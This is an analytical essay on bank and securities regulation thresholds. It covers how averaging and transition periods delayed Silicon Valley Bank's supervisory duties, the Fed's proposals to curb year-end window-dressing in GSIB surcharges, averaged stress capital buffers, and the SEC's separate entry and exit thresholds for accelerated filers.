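SVB Financial Group (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors. When venture capital boomed in 2020 and 2021, its customers deposited the money they raised, and SVB's assets more than doubled in 15 months. The table shows quarter-end assets from SVB's quarterly reports and the average calculated from them, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter-end | Assets | Four-quarter average | Gap | Gap as a share of assets |
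|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 75.0 | – | – | – |
| June 2020 | 85.7 | – | – | – |
| September 2020 | 96.9 | – | – | – |
| December 2020 | 115.5 | 93.3 | 22.2 | 19% |
| March 2021 | 142.3 | 110.1 | 32.2 | 23% |
| June 2021 | 163.4 | 129.5 | 33.9 | 21% |
| September 2021 | 191.0 | 153.1 | 37.9 | 20% |
| December 2021 | 211.5 | 177.1 | 34.4 | 16% |

At the end of March 2021, SVB's four-quarter average was (85.7 + 96.9 + 115.5 + 142.3) / 4 = $110.1 billion, above the entry threshold for the first time. The average was $32 billion below SVB's latest figure of $142.3 billion, a gap of nearly a quarter of the balance sheet.

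The lag was short in time, though. SVB's assets were above $100 billion at the end of December 2020, and the average was above it one quarter later. Linear interpolation between the quarterly figures puts the assets' crossing in mid-October 2020 and the average's in early February 2021, just under four months apart. Fast growth widens the dollar gap between assets and their average, but it also pushes the average over the threshold quickly.

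The gap between SVB's four-quarter average and its latest total assets closed in 2022, when rising interest rates ended the boom and the bank's customers began to spend more than they raised. Its assets fell from about $220 billion in March to $212 billion in December, leaving the average slightly above the latest figure at the end of the year.

### The duties that arrived and those that did not

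The delay after SVB entered the category was much longer. Most of the dates below come from the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2020 | Quarter-end assets exceed $100 billion for the first time |
| 31 March 2021 | The four-quarter average exceeds $100 billion |
| January 2022 | The capital planning rule takes effect for SVB, which also starts monthly liquidity reports |
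| 5 April 2022 | Deadline for the first capital plan |
| Third quarter of 2022 | Liquidity risk-management rules and quarterly liquidity stress tests begin |
| December 2022 | Average short-term wholesale funding passes $50 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | Silicon Valley Bank fails |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | Reduced liquidity ratios would have begun |
| 2024 | First supervisory stress test would have taken place |
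| 1 October 2024 | A capital buffer based on that test would have taken effect |

The review's date, the third quarter of 2022, does not quite fit the text of the rule. If the count started on 31 March 2021, the fifth quarter after that date began on 1 April 2022. The review's date implies a start in the second quarter of 2021, perhaps because SVB filed its March figures then. Either way, SVB had more than twice the threshold amount of assets by the time it had to run liquidity stress tests.

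The supervisory stress test, which the Fed runs itself, was further off because of two delays. A bank that crosses the threshold by 30 September has to comply from 1 January of the second calendar year afterwards, which for SVB meant January 2023. But the Fed tests Category IV banks only in even-numbered years, so SVB's first test would have been in 2024. The capital buffer based on the result would have applied from October 2024, three and a half years after SVB's average crossed the threshold.

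Category IV banks also have to meet standard liquidity ratios, but only if their short-term wholesale funding averages at least $50 billion. SVB passed that figure in December 2022 and had until the fourth quarter of 2023 to comply.

### Thresholds, averaging and transition periods

The higher thresholds of 2018 and 2019, the averaging, and the transition periods (the banking term for grace periods) all lightened SVB's duties, but averaging mattered least. If the Fed had tested a single quarter instead of a four-quarter average, SVB would have crossed the threshold one quarter earlier, at the end of December 2020, and its liquidity duties would also have started one quarter earlier. The stress test would still have come in 2024, because a bank that crossed in December 2020 would have missed that year's September cut-off and joined the same yearly group as one that crossed the following March.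 The capital planning rule has a similar cut-off, so it would have applied from the same date either way.

The transition periods caused a longer delay, putting off the liquidity requirements by about 15 months from the end of March 2021. Without a transition period, SVB could have joined the 2022 round of supervisory stress tests instead of the 2024 round. Annual testing alone would not have helped, because SVB's first test would then have been in 2023 and the bank would have collapsed before the results came out.

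The higher thresholds had the largest effect, delaying new safeguards and ending an existing one. The Federal Reserve calculated that under the earlier rules, which used a four-quarter average of $50 billion, SVB would have submitted its first capital plan by April 2019 and undergone its first supervisory stress test in 2020, followed by annual tests. SVB had also run its own annual stress tests from 2014 to 2018, until the change in the law ended that duty.

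The earlier rules also had transition periods, so the 2020 date already includes some delay. A regulator could have kept the averaging, and even a fairly long transition, and still tested SVB before interest rates rose if the threshold had been low enough for the bank to cross it years earlier.

### Would the older rules have saved the bank?

The best-known part of the Federal Reserve's counterfactual concerns the liquidity coverage ratio, which is a bank's high-quality liquid assets divided by the net cash it would lose in a 30-day crisis. The full requirement is 100%. A reduced version for some Category IV banks counts only 70% of that net cash loss. SVB did not have to meet either requirement when it failed, but the Fed calculated both ratios from SVB's monthly reports.

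| Month-end | Reduced ratio | Full ratio |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 102.1% | 99.3% |
| June 2022 | 101.8% | 89.5% |
| September 2022 | 102.5% | 73.2% |
| December 2022 | 103.1% | 90.8% |
| February 2023 | 102.5% | 82.6% |

In every month from March 2022 to February 2023, SVB would have met the reduced requirement but missed the full one. To meet the full requirement, it would have needed about $8 billion more in high-quality liquid assets in December 2022 and about $14 billion more in February 2023. It would have met the full version of a companion requirement for stable funding over one year.

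If liquid assets stayed the same, cutting outflows by 30% would raise the full ratio of 90.8% to about 130%, but the reduced ratio is only 103%. This is probably because the rule limits how much of a subsidiary's liquid assets the parent may count. When the subsidiary's calculated outflows fall by 30%, the amount of its assets that counts also falls, so the reduced ratio stays just above 100%. The reduced ratio was therefore a poor guide to changes in SVB's position. It barely moved in September 2022, when the full ratio dropped to 73%.

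The pre-2019 rules imposed the full requirement on banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure on the balance sheet. SVB would have been covered because its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2020, not because of its size. The review warns that SVB might have kept its foreign exposure or its assets lower to avoid the extra duties. Ewens and colleagues found this kind of bunching among listed companies. If SVB had done the same, it would have avoided the full requirement under the old rules as well.

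SVB might also have behaved better if the ratio had applied to it. The Fed notes that a bank subject to the ratio might have watched its liquidity more closely or held different assets, and quarterly publication would have exposed a shortfall to customers and investors. SVB had no reason to aim for 100% in 2022, so its figures for that year cannot establish that it would have missed the requirement if it had been bound by it.

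It is also unclear whether a ratio of 100% would have been enough. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected requests for about $100 billion more the next day. An extra $14 billion would have covered a third of the withdrawals on 9 March. The stronger argument for the ratio is that it might have forced SVB to change course a year earlier, before depositors panicked.

The evidence on capital is similar. Under the older rules, SVB would have had to deduct unrealised losses on "available-for-sale" securities, which it might sell before they mature, from its highest-quality capital. At the end of 2022, this would have cut that capital from $13.7 billion to $11.8 billion, and its ratio to risk-weighted assets from 12.1% to 10.4%, still above the 7% minimum, which included a standard buffer. The deduction would have left out losses on bonds that SVB planned to hold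 to maturity. Those losses were about $15 billion, according to its annual report, which was more than all of its highest-quality capital.

Even an earlier stress test might have missed the problem, because the Fed's severe scenarios from 2020 to 2022 combined recessions with low or falling interest rates, and SVB was vulnerable to rising ones. Under the older rules, SVB's own tests would have had to explore risks specific to the bank and might have been more useful.

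### The case against management and supervisors

Many people who studied the failure put less weight on the rules. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, listed four conclusions in the letter that introduced the review. The first was that the bank's board and managers had failed to manage its risks. The second and third were that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable SVB became as it grew, and had done too little to make it fix the problems they did find. The fourth was that the 2019 rules and a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

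Events after the third quarter of 2022 support this view. By then SVB had to hold enough liquid assets to pass its own 30-day stress test, but the Federal Reserve found that it held too few. Supervisors had not compelled the bank to comply.

But the effects of supervision and timing are hard to separate. The liquidity duties had applied for only about eight months when the bank failed. If they had started in 2021, SVB would have recorded its shortfalls earlier, and supervisors would have had more time to insist on a remedy while the bank could still sell its bonds without large losses. The review itself attributes some of the bank's weakness to the long transition periods, which it says delayed measures that may have made SVB more resilient.

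Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in September 2025 that the Fed was examining the failure again, focusing on whether supervisors had captured the bank's actual risks, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025).

### Unrealised losses and other changes since the failure

The averaging and exit tests have not changed since SVB's failure, but a March 2026 proposal would restore some of the requirements SVB avoided. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would require banks in Categories III and IV to include most unrealised gains and losses on available-for-sale securities in their capital, phased in over five years. SVB's unrealised losses appeared in early 2022 and peaked in the third quarter of that year. If rates rose as quickly again early in the phase-in, banks' capital would reflect only part of the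 losses.

A five-year phase-in for a new rule gives all existing banks the same period to adjust, and then it ends. The transition periods that delayed SVB's duties start again for each bank that enters the category, however fast it is growing.

Small banks may report a single simple capital ratio instead of the usual risk-based ones if they keep it above a set level. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* (2026) describes a final rule that lowers this level from 9% to 8% and extends the grace period for banks that temporarily fall below it from two quarters to four. A bank that recovers in that time keeps the simpler treatment, so this grace period, unlike the one in the Digital Services Act, spares an entity the consequences of briefly crossing a threshold.

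| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| $100 billion category, with its entry and exit tests | In force |
| Four quarters of grace for small banks | Final, in effect since 1 July 2026 |
| Five-year phase-in of unrealised securities losses | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Higher, indexed Fed thresholds | Proposal in preparation |
| Resolution-plan threshold raised from $50 billion to $100 billion and indexed | Proposed in June 2026 |

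The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the deposit insurer, requires plans for dealing with a failed bank. The last row concerns a proposal on these plans, reported by the ABA Banking Journal. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, Bowman testified on 1 December 2026 that the Fed expected to complete its main capital rules shortly, but gave no date.

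### Moving the line with the economy

A fixed dollar threshold gets stricter every year as prices and the economy grow, so a bank that keeps the same share of the banking system will eventually cross it. Bowman suggested in January 2026 that the Fed adjust its thresholds by nominal GDP, the value of national output before correcting for inflation, as Banking Dive reported. The two main bank associations asked for automatic adjustment in a June letter, covered by ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026). Fed governor Christopher Waller, quoted in the ABA Banking Journal, has argued that a bank's importance to the system depends on its size relative to the US economy.

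Waller's argument supports indexing thresholds to GDP rather than prices. If the economy grows by 2% a year after inflation, a threshold that rises only with prices will slowly catch banks whose size relative to the economy has not changed. In 2025, the FDIC proposed indexing some of its own thresholds to prices. According to American Banker's *FDIC proposes indexing thresholds, rescinds Biden ILC rule*, updates every two years could only raise the thresholds, and limits set by statute would not change.

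*Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates a rise of 41.8% since the last update, which would take the $100 billion threshold to about $142 billion and the $700 billion threshold to about $993 billion. Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026) reported in September that a proposal was likely before the end of the year. 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's fuller account of the Reuters report, gives figures of about $150 billion and $960 billion. These are rises of 50% and 37%, so a single index could not produce both without rounding or some other adjustment. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) also reported in October that the Fed planned to raise the thresholds.

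The Fed cannot change all of these thresholds itself. According to 证券时报, Congress would have to change the $100 billion threshold for supervisory stress tests and the $250 billion threshold for the general standards, while the Fed controls the $700 billion threshold and the capital planning, liquidity and reporting duties it added at $100 billion. A bank with $120 billion in assets could therefore be freed from some duties but not others.

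Banks told Reuters that crossing $100 billion in assets can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year, and they have long complained that the thresholds encourage them to stay small. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks in the past decade. That is consistent with banks bunching below the thresholds, but mergers face other obstacles too, and we can't tell from the number of deals how many banks would have merged if the thresholds had been higher.

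With an entry threshold of $150 billion in 2021, SVB's average would have crossed two quarters later, at the end of September instead of the end of March. By the Fed review's way of counting, the liquidity requirements would have begun in January 2023, about ten weeks before the bank failed. Indexing the actual threshold to nominal GDP would have made little difference on its own, because GDP grew by only a few per cent between 2019 and early 2021, and SVB's average was already 10% above the threshold when it crossed.

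EconoTimes reports that the Fed is considering a five-year indexing mechanism. If that means the threshold stays fixed for five years and then jumps, a bank that grows in line with the economy could gain and lose the status on a regular cycle. Suppose the threshold is $150 billion, the bank has $135 billion in assets, and both the bank and nominal GDP grow by 5% a year. The bank's four-quarter average passes the threshold after two and three-quarter years, and the liquidity duties start a year later. At the end of the fifth year, the threshold rises to $191 billion. The bank then has $172 billion and has been below the new threshold in each of the last four quarters, so it loses the status immediately if the exit test applies the new threshold to past quarters. It will have been subject to the duties for 15 months, and at the same growth rate they will apply again in the next cycle. Annual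 indexing would keep the bank at 90% of the threshold throughout, so it would never gain the status.

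## Year-end figures versus averages for the largest US banks

The Federal Reserve averages four quarters of assets to decide whether a bank belongs in its $100 billion category. It also requires extra capital from the eight US banks whose failure would do the most damage, but most of the figures it uses to set that requirement come from a single day, 31 December. The banks know the date in advance, so they can shrink for a few days around it and grow again in January. In March 2026 the Fed proposed replacing most of the year-end figures with averages.

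### From indicators to a charge

Regulators call these eight banks global systemically important banks (GSIBs) and the extra requirement the GSIB surcharge. The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, added to the bank's other capital requirements. A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The Federal Reserve's *Large bank capital requirements* (2026) lists surcharges of 1.5% for Wells Fargo and 3.5% for Goldman Sachs.

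The Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)*, describes the current system. To get its score, a large bank divides each of twelve indicators, such as its claims on other financial institutions, by a worldwide total for big banks. It then weights the results and adds them up in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank that scores 130 or more is a GSIB.

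A GSIB then calculates a second score under method 2, which uses fixed multipliers instead of worldwide totals and includes the bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding. A method 2 score between 130 and 229 means a surcharge of 1.0%, and each further band of 100 points adds half a percentage point. The bank is subject to the higher of the two methods' surcharges.

Each boundary between bands is therefore a separate threshold. A bank with a method 2 score of 329 has a surcharge of 1.5%, and one with a score of 330 has a surcharge of 2.0%. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, that one-point difference raises required capital by $5 billion.

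### What happens to derivatives in December

Banks calculate method 2 scores every quarter, but only the year-end score counts towards the surcharge, according to Risk.net's *G-Sib regime*. The most careful US evidence on window-dressing, in which banks shrink temporarily for a reporting date, comes from Berry, Khan and Rezende. They measured how GSIBs' indicators change in the fourth quarter relative to other quarters, then compared this with the same change at large banks that pay no surcharge, to remove any seasonal pattern common to both groups.

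Their early estimates, from public data, covered 13 indicators. The only statistically significant drop was in the notional value of over-the-counter derivatives (the face value of privately negotiated contracts such as interest rate swaps), which fell 13.4% at GSIBs relative to the other banks. The quarterly data on these indicators start only after the Fed introduced surcharges, so they can't show whether the surcharges caused the drop. The economists therefore used older data and found that the year-end drop had grown since the surcharges began. Interest rate swaps accounted for most of it.

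Berry and colleagues also tested whether banks cut the indicators they benefit from cutting. Some indicators help determine whether a bank is a GSIB but do not affect the size of its surcharge, and two others were already averages. GSIBs should have little reason to reduce any of these at year-end, and the results supported that prediction. I find this more persuasive than the size of the drop, because a general slowdown in December would not be limited to the indicators that affect the surcharge and are measured at year-end.

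A 13.4% fall in one indicator has little effect on the total score. Derivatives are one of three indicators in one of the five categories, so with equal weights they make up about a fifteenth of the score. The cut would lower a score of 335 by about three points, which helps a bank just above a band boundary but not one in the middle of a band. The Fed has observed that method 2 scores tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at year-end, like the bunching seen below other thresholds.

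Banks elsewhere also shrink at year-end. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that systemically important banks cut a range of activities and so lowered their capital requirements. The effect was stronger where the incentive was greater and where the balance sheet was easier to adjust. Behn and colleagues warned that these cuts may distort the ranking of banks and understate their importance. When a score depends on a bank's share of a worldwide total, a bank that shrinks at year-end also slightly raises the scores of banks that don't.

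The Financial Services Forum, whose members are the eight GSIBs, disputes the US evidence in *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*. It found no clear case of systematic window-dressing in data from 2018 to 2023, and suggests that economic forces affecting all banks may explain some of the pattern. The comparison with other banks partly answers this objection, though GSIBs might still have customers who trade unusually little in December. Even if the Forum is right, averaging would be an improvement, because a seasonal low misrepresents a bank's usual size as much as a manipulated one does.

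### Year-end, monthly and daily readings

The proposal would base scores on averages over the calendar year. GSIBs would average daily values for the indicators they can adjust most easily, including derivatives, traded securities and claims on other financial institutions. For certain off-balance-sheet items, month-end values would be enough. The banks would average monthly values for indicators that are harder to measure or manipulate, such as cross-border claims and assets so illiquid that they have no observable price.

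Suppose a bank has a method 2 score of 335, including 50 points from one indicator. It cuts that indicator by 20% for the last five business days of the year, then restores it. The table assumes a year of 250 business days and shows the surcharge under the current bands and the proposal's narrower ones.

| Measurement | Fall in score | Measured score | Surcharge, 100-point bands | Surcharge, 20-point bands |
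|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | – | 335.0 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Year-end value | 10.0 | 325.0 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Average of 4 quarter-ends | 2.5 | 332.5 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of 12 month-ends | 0.8 | 334.2 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of 250 daily values | 0.2 | 334.8 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Under the year-end measure, shrinking for five days lowers the bank's surcharge by half a percentage point. Any of the averages would prevent this cut. If the bank instead shrinks for five days around every month-end, all twelve monthly readings are low and the monthly average falls by the full 10 points, even though the bank is at its normal size on 190 of the 250 days. The daily average falls by only 2.4 points. To lower the daily average by 10 points, the bank would have to keep the indicator 20% smaller all year.

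Daily readings do much less to smooth out ordinary fluctuations, because they are so closely correlated that averaging 250 of them removes little more noise than averaging 12. The Federal Reserve likewise sees little gain from daily values for indicators that banks cannot easily change around a particular date.

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has faced the same choice. According to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*, the committee asked banks about month-end, quarter-end and daily averages, and preferred daily averages.

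### Smaller steps instead of a separate exit threshold

The Fed chose 100-point bands in 2015 so that modest changes in a bank's indicators would not usually change its surcharge. It now proposes 20-point bands, each adding 0.1 percentage points to the surcharge. A score of 189 or less would mean a surcharge of 1.0%. Above that, the surcharge would be 1.0% plus 0.1% × (score − 189) / 20, with the fraction rounded up to a whole number. A bank in the middle of a current band would keep the same surcharge, while the surcharge would be up to 0.2 percentage points higher for a bank near the top and up to 0.2 percentage points lower for one near the bottom.

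Narrow bands do not stop banks from moving back and forth between them. Suppose two banks have true scores of 325 and 280, and each year's measured score includes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| True score | Width of bands | Years in which the surcharge changes | Average change between years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 325 | 100 points | 43% | 0.21 percentage points |
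| 325 | 20 points | 51% | 0.06 percentage points |
| 280 | 100 points | Almost none | Almost zero |
| 280 | 20 points | 48% | 0.05 percentage points |

With narrow bands, the bank near the boundary changes surcharge slightly more often, but its average change is only about a quarter as large. The bank in the middle of a band, whose surcharge never changed before, now sometimes moves too. All the banks face small adjustments, instead of a few facing a large one.

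A separate exit threshold would keep the surcharge steadier, but two banks with the same score could then face different surcharges for years. Narrow bands avoid this problem. They suit capital requirements, which can be adjusted in small steps, such as from 1.7% to 1.8%. A duty to commission an audit or submit a plan can't be divided so finely. Even with narrow bands, a bank that becomes a GSIB would still jump from no surcharge to at least 1.0%.

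### Multipliers that follow the economy

Fixed multipliers, like fixed dollar thresholds, get stricter as the economy grows. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight banks' combined method 2 scores rose 18%, while their scores relative to the worldwide totals fell 3%. The Federal Reserve attributes the gap to the fixed multipliers and would divide most of them by 1.2 to remove it.

From then on, the multipliers would fall each year as three-year average nominal GDP grows. In 2028, for example, the adjustment would be average GDP for 2025–2027 divided by average GDP for 2024–2026. This averaging window applies to GDP rather than to the bank's own figures. If GDP normally grows by 4% a year but jumps by 10% in one year, the adjustment is about 6% in each of three years. The score of a bank that grows exactly with the economy rises by nearly 4% in the year of the jump, then returns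 to its earlier level over the next two years.

If the multipliers rose whenever GDP fell, banks would need more capital in a recession, just as their losses mounted. A three-year average makes this less likely, and the proposal prevents it by leaving the multipliers unchanged if the average declines.

### Two years for an increase, one for a reduction

Under section 217.403 of the Fed's capital rules, an increase in a bank's surcharge takes effect a year later than a decrease would. For example, the surcharge a bank calculates in 2027 from its 2026 figures applies from 1 January 2028 if it has gone down, or from 1 January 2029 if it has gone up.

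This is the reverse of the Digital Services Act, which brings platforms in quickly and releases them slowly. The practical reason is that a bank may need to retain profits for several quarters to build up capital, but needs no time to meet a lower requirement. The extra year can also cancel the effect of briefly crossing a threshold. If a bank's score rises in the figures for 2026 and falls back in those for 2027, the increase and the reduction in its capital requirement are both due on 1 January 2029. If the later calculation prevails, the temporary rise never affects the bank's requirement. The proposal clarifies what happens in this situation.

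For a growing bank, averaging would lengthen the delay. The average for a year roughly matches the bank's size in the middle of that year, so a surcharge that begins in January 2029 would reflect its size in mid-2026. A bank growing 10% a year would be about 27% larger by then, compared with 21% if the Fed had used the year-end figure. That seems tolerable for a large, established bank, but much less so for one growing as fast as Silicon Valley Bank did.

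### Costs, incentives and the missing final rule

Averages require more data than year-end figures. To limit the extra work, the Fed asks for daily values mainly where banks already keep them for accounting, risk management or other reports. Smaller banks would not have to collect new daily or monthly figures. Those that must calculate a score to see whether they have become GSIBs would average the figures from their four quarterly reports.

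Averaging may also weaken a bank's incentive to shrink permanently. If a bank sheds a fifth of its derivatives on 1 October, the indicator falls by 20% under the year-end measure but by only 5% in that year's average, so the bank waits another year for the full benefit. Averaging also favours a bank that buys a competitor in October, because three quarters of the year's average comes from before the purchase. The Fed asked for comments on how to treat mergers and large sales.

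Narrow bands partly compensate for this weaker incentive. At present, a bank with a score of 425 must reduce it by 96 points to lower its surcharge. With 20-point bands, a reduction of only 16 points would lower the surcharge by 0.1 percentage points.

The banks are divided over a different part of the proposal. The current rules measure short-term wholesale funding relative to a bank's risk-weighted assets, and the Fed wants to use the absolute amount. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about this change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. The advocacy group Better Markets (2026) supports some elements of the proposal and opposes others. It lists eight legal and procedural deficiencies that it wants the Fed to address in a separate notice before issuing a final rule.

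The rule was still not final in early December 2026. Bowman expects to complete the capital rules shortly, including the surcharge framework, according to EconoTimes. She expected a vote on the related Basel rules before the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). Until the Fed adopts the surcharge changes, 31 December remains the measurement date.

### Averaging two stress tests

The Fed has already adopted averaging for another capital requirement, the stress capital buffer. The buffer equals the projected fall in a bank's main capital ratio in the supervisory stress test, plus four quarters of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. In April 2025 the Fed's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement* proposed using the average fall from the last two annual tests. It also proposed moving the date a new buffer takes effect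 from 1 October to 1 January, to give banks another quarter to prepare.

The problem here was changing stress test results, not manipulation. A bank's result can change because its business has changed, but also because the Fed has chosen a different hypothetical recession or revised its models. Averaging dampens all of these changes, whether or not they reflect a change in the bank's risk.

The Fed estimates that the final rules should cut the yearly volatility of the requirement by about half (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Simple arithmetic gives the same answer if each year's result is independent of the last. The two-year average drops one old result and adds a new one, each with a weight of one half, so the typical change between years is half as large. If changes in the results tend to last, the reduction is only about 29%.

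Averaging also slows the response to real deterioration. If stress tests project a 3% fall in a bank's capital ratio one year and a 5% fall in each of the next two, the average is 4% after the first worse test and reaches 5% after the second. The Fed could have avoided this delay by applying increases at once and averaging only reductions, but the requirement would then have been higher on average.

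Averaging can also lower the requirement for a bank near the 2.5% minimum. Suppose that, leaving dividends aside, a bank's results alternate between 1.5% and 4.5%. With annual results, its buffer alternates between 2.5% and 4.5%, for an average of 3.5%. With the two-year average, its buffer is always 3.0%. The Fed expects no material effect on capital requirements overall, but requirements could still fall for a few banks.

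The Fed's board approved the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging will begin in 2028 so that both tests in the first average use models the public has had a chance to comment on. Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that the reforms as a whole would significantly weaken the stress test and with it the banks' resilience. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) argues that averaging itself makes the requirement less volatile without making the banks less fragile.

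## Separate entry and exit thresholds in US securities reporting

The SEC, the US securities regulator, also uses a figure from a single day to sort listed companies by size. It sets a lower threshold for leaving each size category than for entering it, rather than averaging the figure. A company becomes an "accelerated filer" when its public float, the market value of its outside investors' shares, reaches $75 million, and normally remains one until its float falls below $60 million. In May 2026 the SEC proposed replacing these gaps with a requirement for two years of readings.

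### Public float and the duties that depend on it

The SEC treats public float as a rough guide to how closely the market follows a company, and expects companies with a large float to have the staff and systems to report quickly. The thresholds below come from the SEC's *§ 240.12b–2 Definitions* (2024), and the reporting deadlines run from the end of the year or quarter.

| Category | Enters at a float of | Leaves at a float | Annual report | Quarterly report | Auditor's attestation |
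|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filer | $700 million | Below $560 million | 60 days | 40 days | Yes |
| Accelerated filer | $75 million | Below $60 million | 75 days | 40 days | Yes |
| Non-accelerated filer | – | – | 90 days | 45 days | No |

The auditor's attestation is the expensive requirement. A company's managers must assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. In the two upper categories, the auditor must also examine and report on that assessment. Much of the cost is fixed, so it burdens small companies most. The filing deadlines matter less. According to the SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020), accelerated filers submitted their annual reports after 70 days on average between 2014 and 2018, and 63% filed more than five days early.

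Besides meeting the float test, a company must have been reporting to the SEC for at least a year before it can enter either category. Since 2020, most companies with annual revenue below $100 million have stayed out of both categories as long as their float is below $700 million. Many newly listed companies are also exempt from the attestation for up to five years. The $75 million threshold therefore matters mainly to companies with a small float but substantial revenue.

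### From a two-year condition to a lower line

When the SEC created the accelerated category in 2002, a company could leave it only after qualifying as a small business at two successive year-ends. The SEC (2005) replaced this condition with separate exit thresholds when it added the large accelerated category.

The SEC first proposed wide gaps between entry and exit, with exit thresholds of $25 million for accelerated filers and $75 million for large accelerated filers. Several accounting firms wanted the entry and exit thresholds to be the same. Deloitte and PwC argued that measuring float over a period could keep companies' status stable even with a higher exit threshold. The SEC ultimately set the exit thresholds at $50 million and $500 million, respectively, and continued to measure float on a single date. It thought the new exit rules would partly address concerns about fluctuating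 prices.

In 2020 the SEC narrowed the gaps between entry and exit thresholds to their present size. It thought the old exit thresholds were too low and kept more companies in the categories than it had intended. It still wanted some gap, because without one companies would have to keep revising their reporting schedules and reconsidering whether they needed an attestation, and investors would spend more on judging how reliable the accounts were.

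The new exit thresholds are 80% of the entry thresholds, the same ratio the SEC had already adopted for smaller reporting companies, a related category. The SEC described 80% as a balance between the frequent reclassification that a higher percentage would cause and the delayed exits that a lower one would cause.

The SEC expected the 2020 amendments to move 527 companies into the non-accelerated category, but only seven of them because of the new $60 million exit threshold. Nearly all the others qualified through the new revenue test. Two of the seven were already exempt from the attestation requirement as young companies, so narrowing the gap between the entry and exit thresholds would free only five companies from it.

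### One company over five years

Suppose a company's float is $72, $78, $70, $58 and $76 million in successive years. The company starts outside the accelerated category and meets all the other tests for entering. The table shows whether it is in the category each year under a single threshold and under the two gaps the SEC has used.

| Year | Float | Single threshold at $75 million | Exit below $60 million (since 2020) | Exit below $50 million (2005–2020) |
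|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $72 million | Out | Out | Out |
| 2 | $78 million | In | In | In |
| 3 | $70 million | Out | In | In |
| 4 | $58 million | Out | Out | In |
| 5 | $76 million | In | In | In |
| Changes of status | | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The current gap changes the result only in the third year, so the company needs an attestation for three years instead of two. It still changes status three times, as it would under a single threshold, because its float of $58 million is just below the exit threshold. Under the older, wider gap, the company would have changed status only once, but it would have stayed in the category in a year when its float was 23% below the entry threshold.

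### A price from one day in June

A company values its float on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter, which is at the end of June if its fiscal year is the calendar year. It multiplies the shares that outsiders hold by the last sale price, or by the average of the bid and ask prices. It determines its status at the end of the fiscal year, and the new status applies from that year's annual report. The SEC defended the mid-year date in 2005 on the grounds that it gives companies six months' notice. But a company with a float of $78 million in June enters the category even if its float has dropped to $50 million by December.

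Public float is a noisy measure because share prices depend on investors' expectations, which can change much faster than the business does. A rise in interest rates or a loss of enthusiasm for one industry can cut the float of many companies at once, even though their staff, sales and accounts have not changed. Some commenters on the 2020 rule preferred revenue because they considered it more predictable. Another pointed out that a company with little revenue can still have a high market value, and so expose many investors to a loss.

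### How wide the gap should be

How wide the gap between thresholds needs to be depends on how much readings vary. If a company's float varies around a steady value halfway between the two thresholds, with independent errors from year to year, a gap of two standard deviations puts each threshold one standard deviation from that value. The company then changes status at 16% of readings. The figure falls to 7% with a gap of three standard deviations and 2% with four. By this measure, the $15 million gap between $60 million and $75 million works very well if the standard deviation is about $4 million.

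The float of a small listed company varies by far more than that, and it does not vary around a steady value. A share price that has fallen by a fifth is about as likely to fall further as to recover, so it is useful to compare the gap with a typical change over a year.

Suppose a company enters with a float of exactly $75 million. The table gives the probability that it leaves at the next annual test, assuming that the change in the logarithm of its float is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to the volatility. For a $60 million exit threshold and a volatility of 40%, the threshold is ln(60/75) / 0.4 = −0.56 standard deviations from the mean, which gives a probability of 29%.

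| Annual volatility | Exit below $75 million | Exit below $60 million | Exit below $50 million | Exit below $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 13% | 2% | Almost none |
| 40% | 50% | 29% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 50% | 35% | 25% | 3% |

Small companies' shares tend to be in the lower half of this table. For these companies, the current gap prevents fewer than half of the immediate exits that a single threshold would allow. The SEC would have to set the exit threshold at about $39 million to reduce the chance of an immediate exit to 5% at a volatility of 40%. A company could then remain subject to the full duties for years with little more than half the float required for entry. The $25 million exit threshold proposed in 2005 would have reduced switching further, but would have classified companies even less accurately.

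A separate exit threshold therefore suits a measure that fluctuates fairly little, because a modest gap between the entry and exit thresholds covers most of the noise. No width works well for share prices, where a gap of 20% absorbs only small dips.

The same reasoning applies where a category brings benefits and the exit threshold is higher than the entry threshold. For example, countries leave the UN's list of least developed countries at a higher income than the one at which they enter it.

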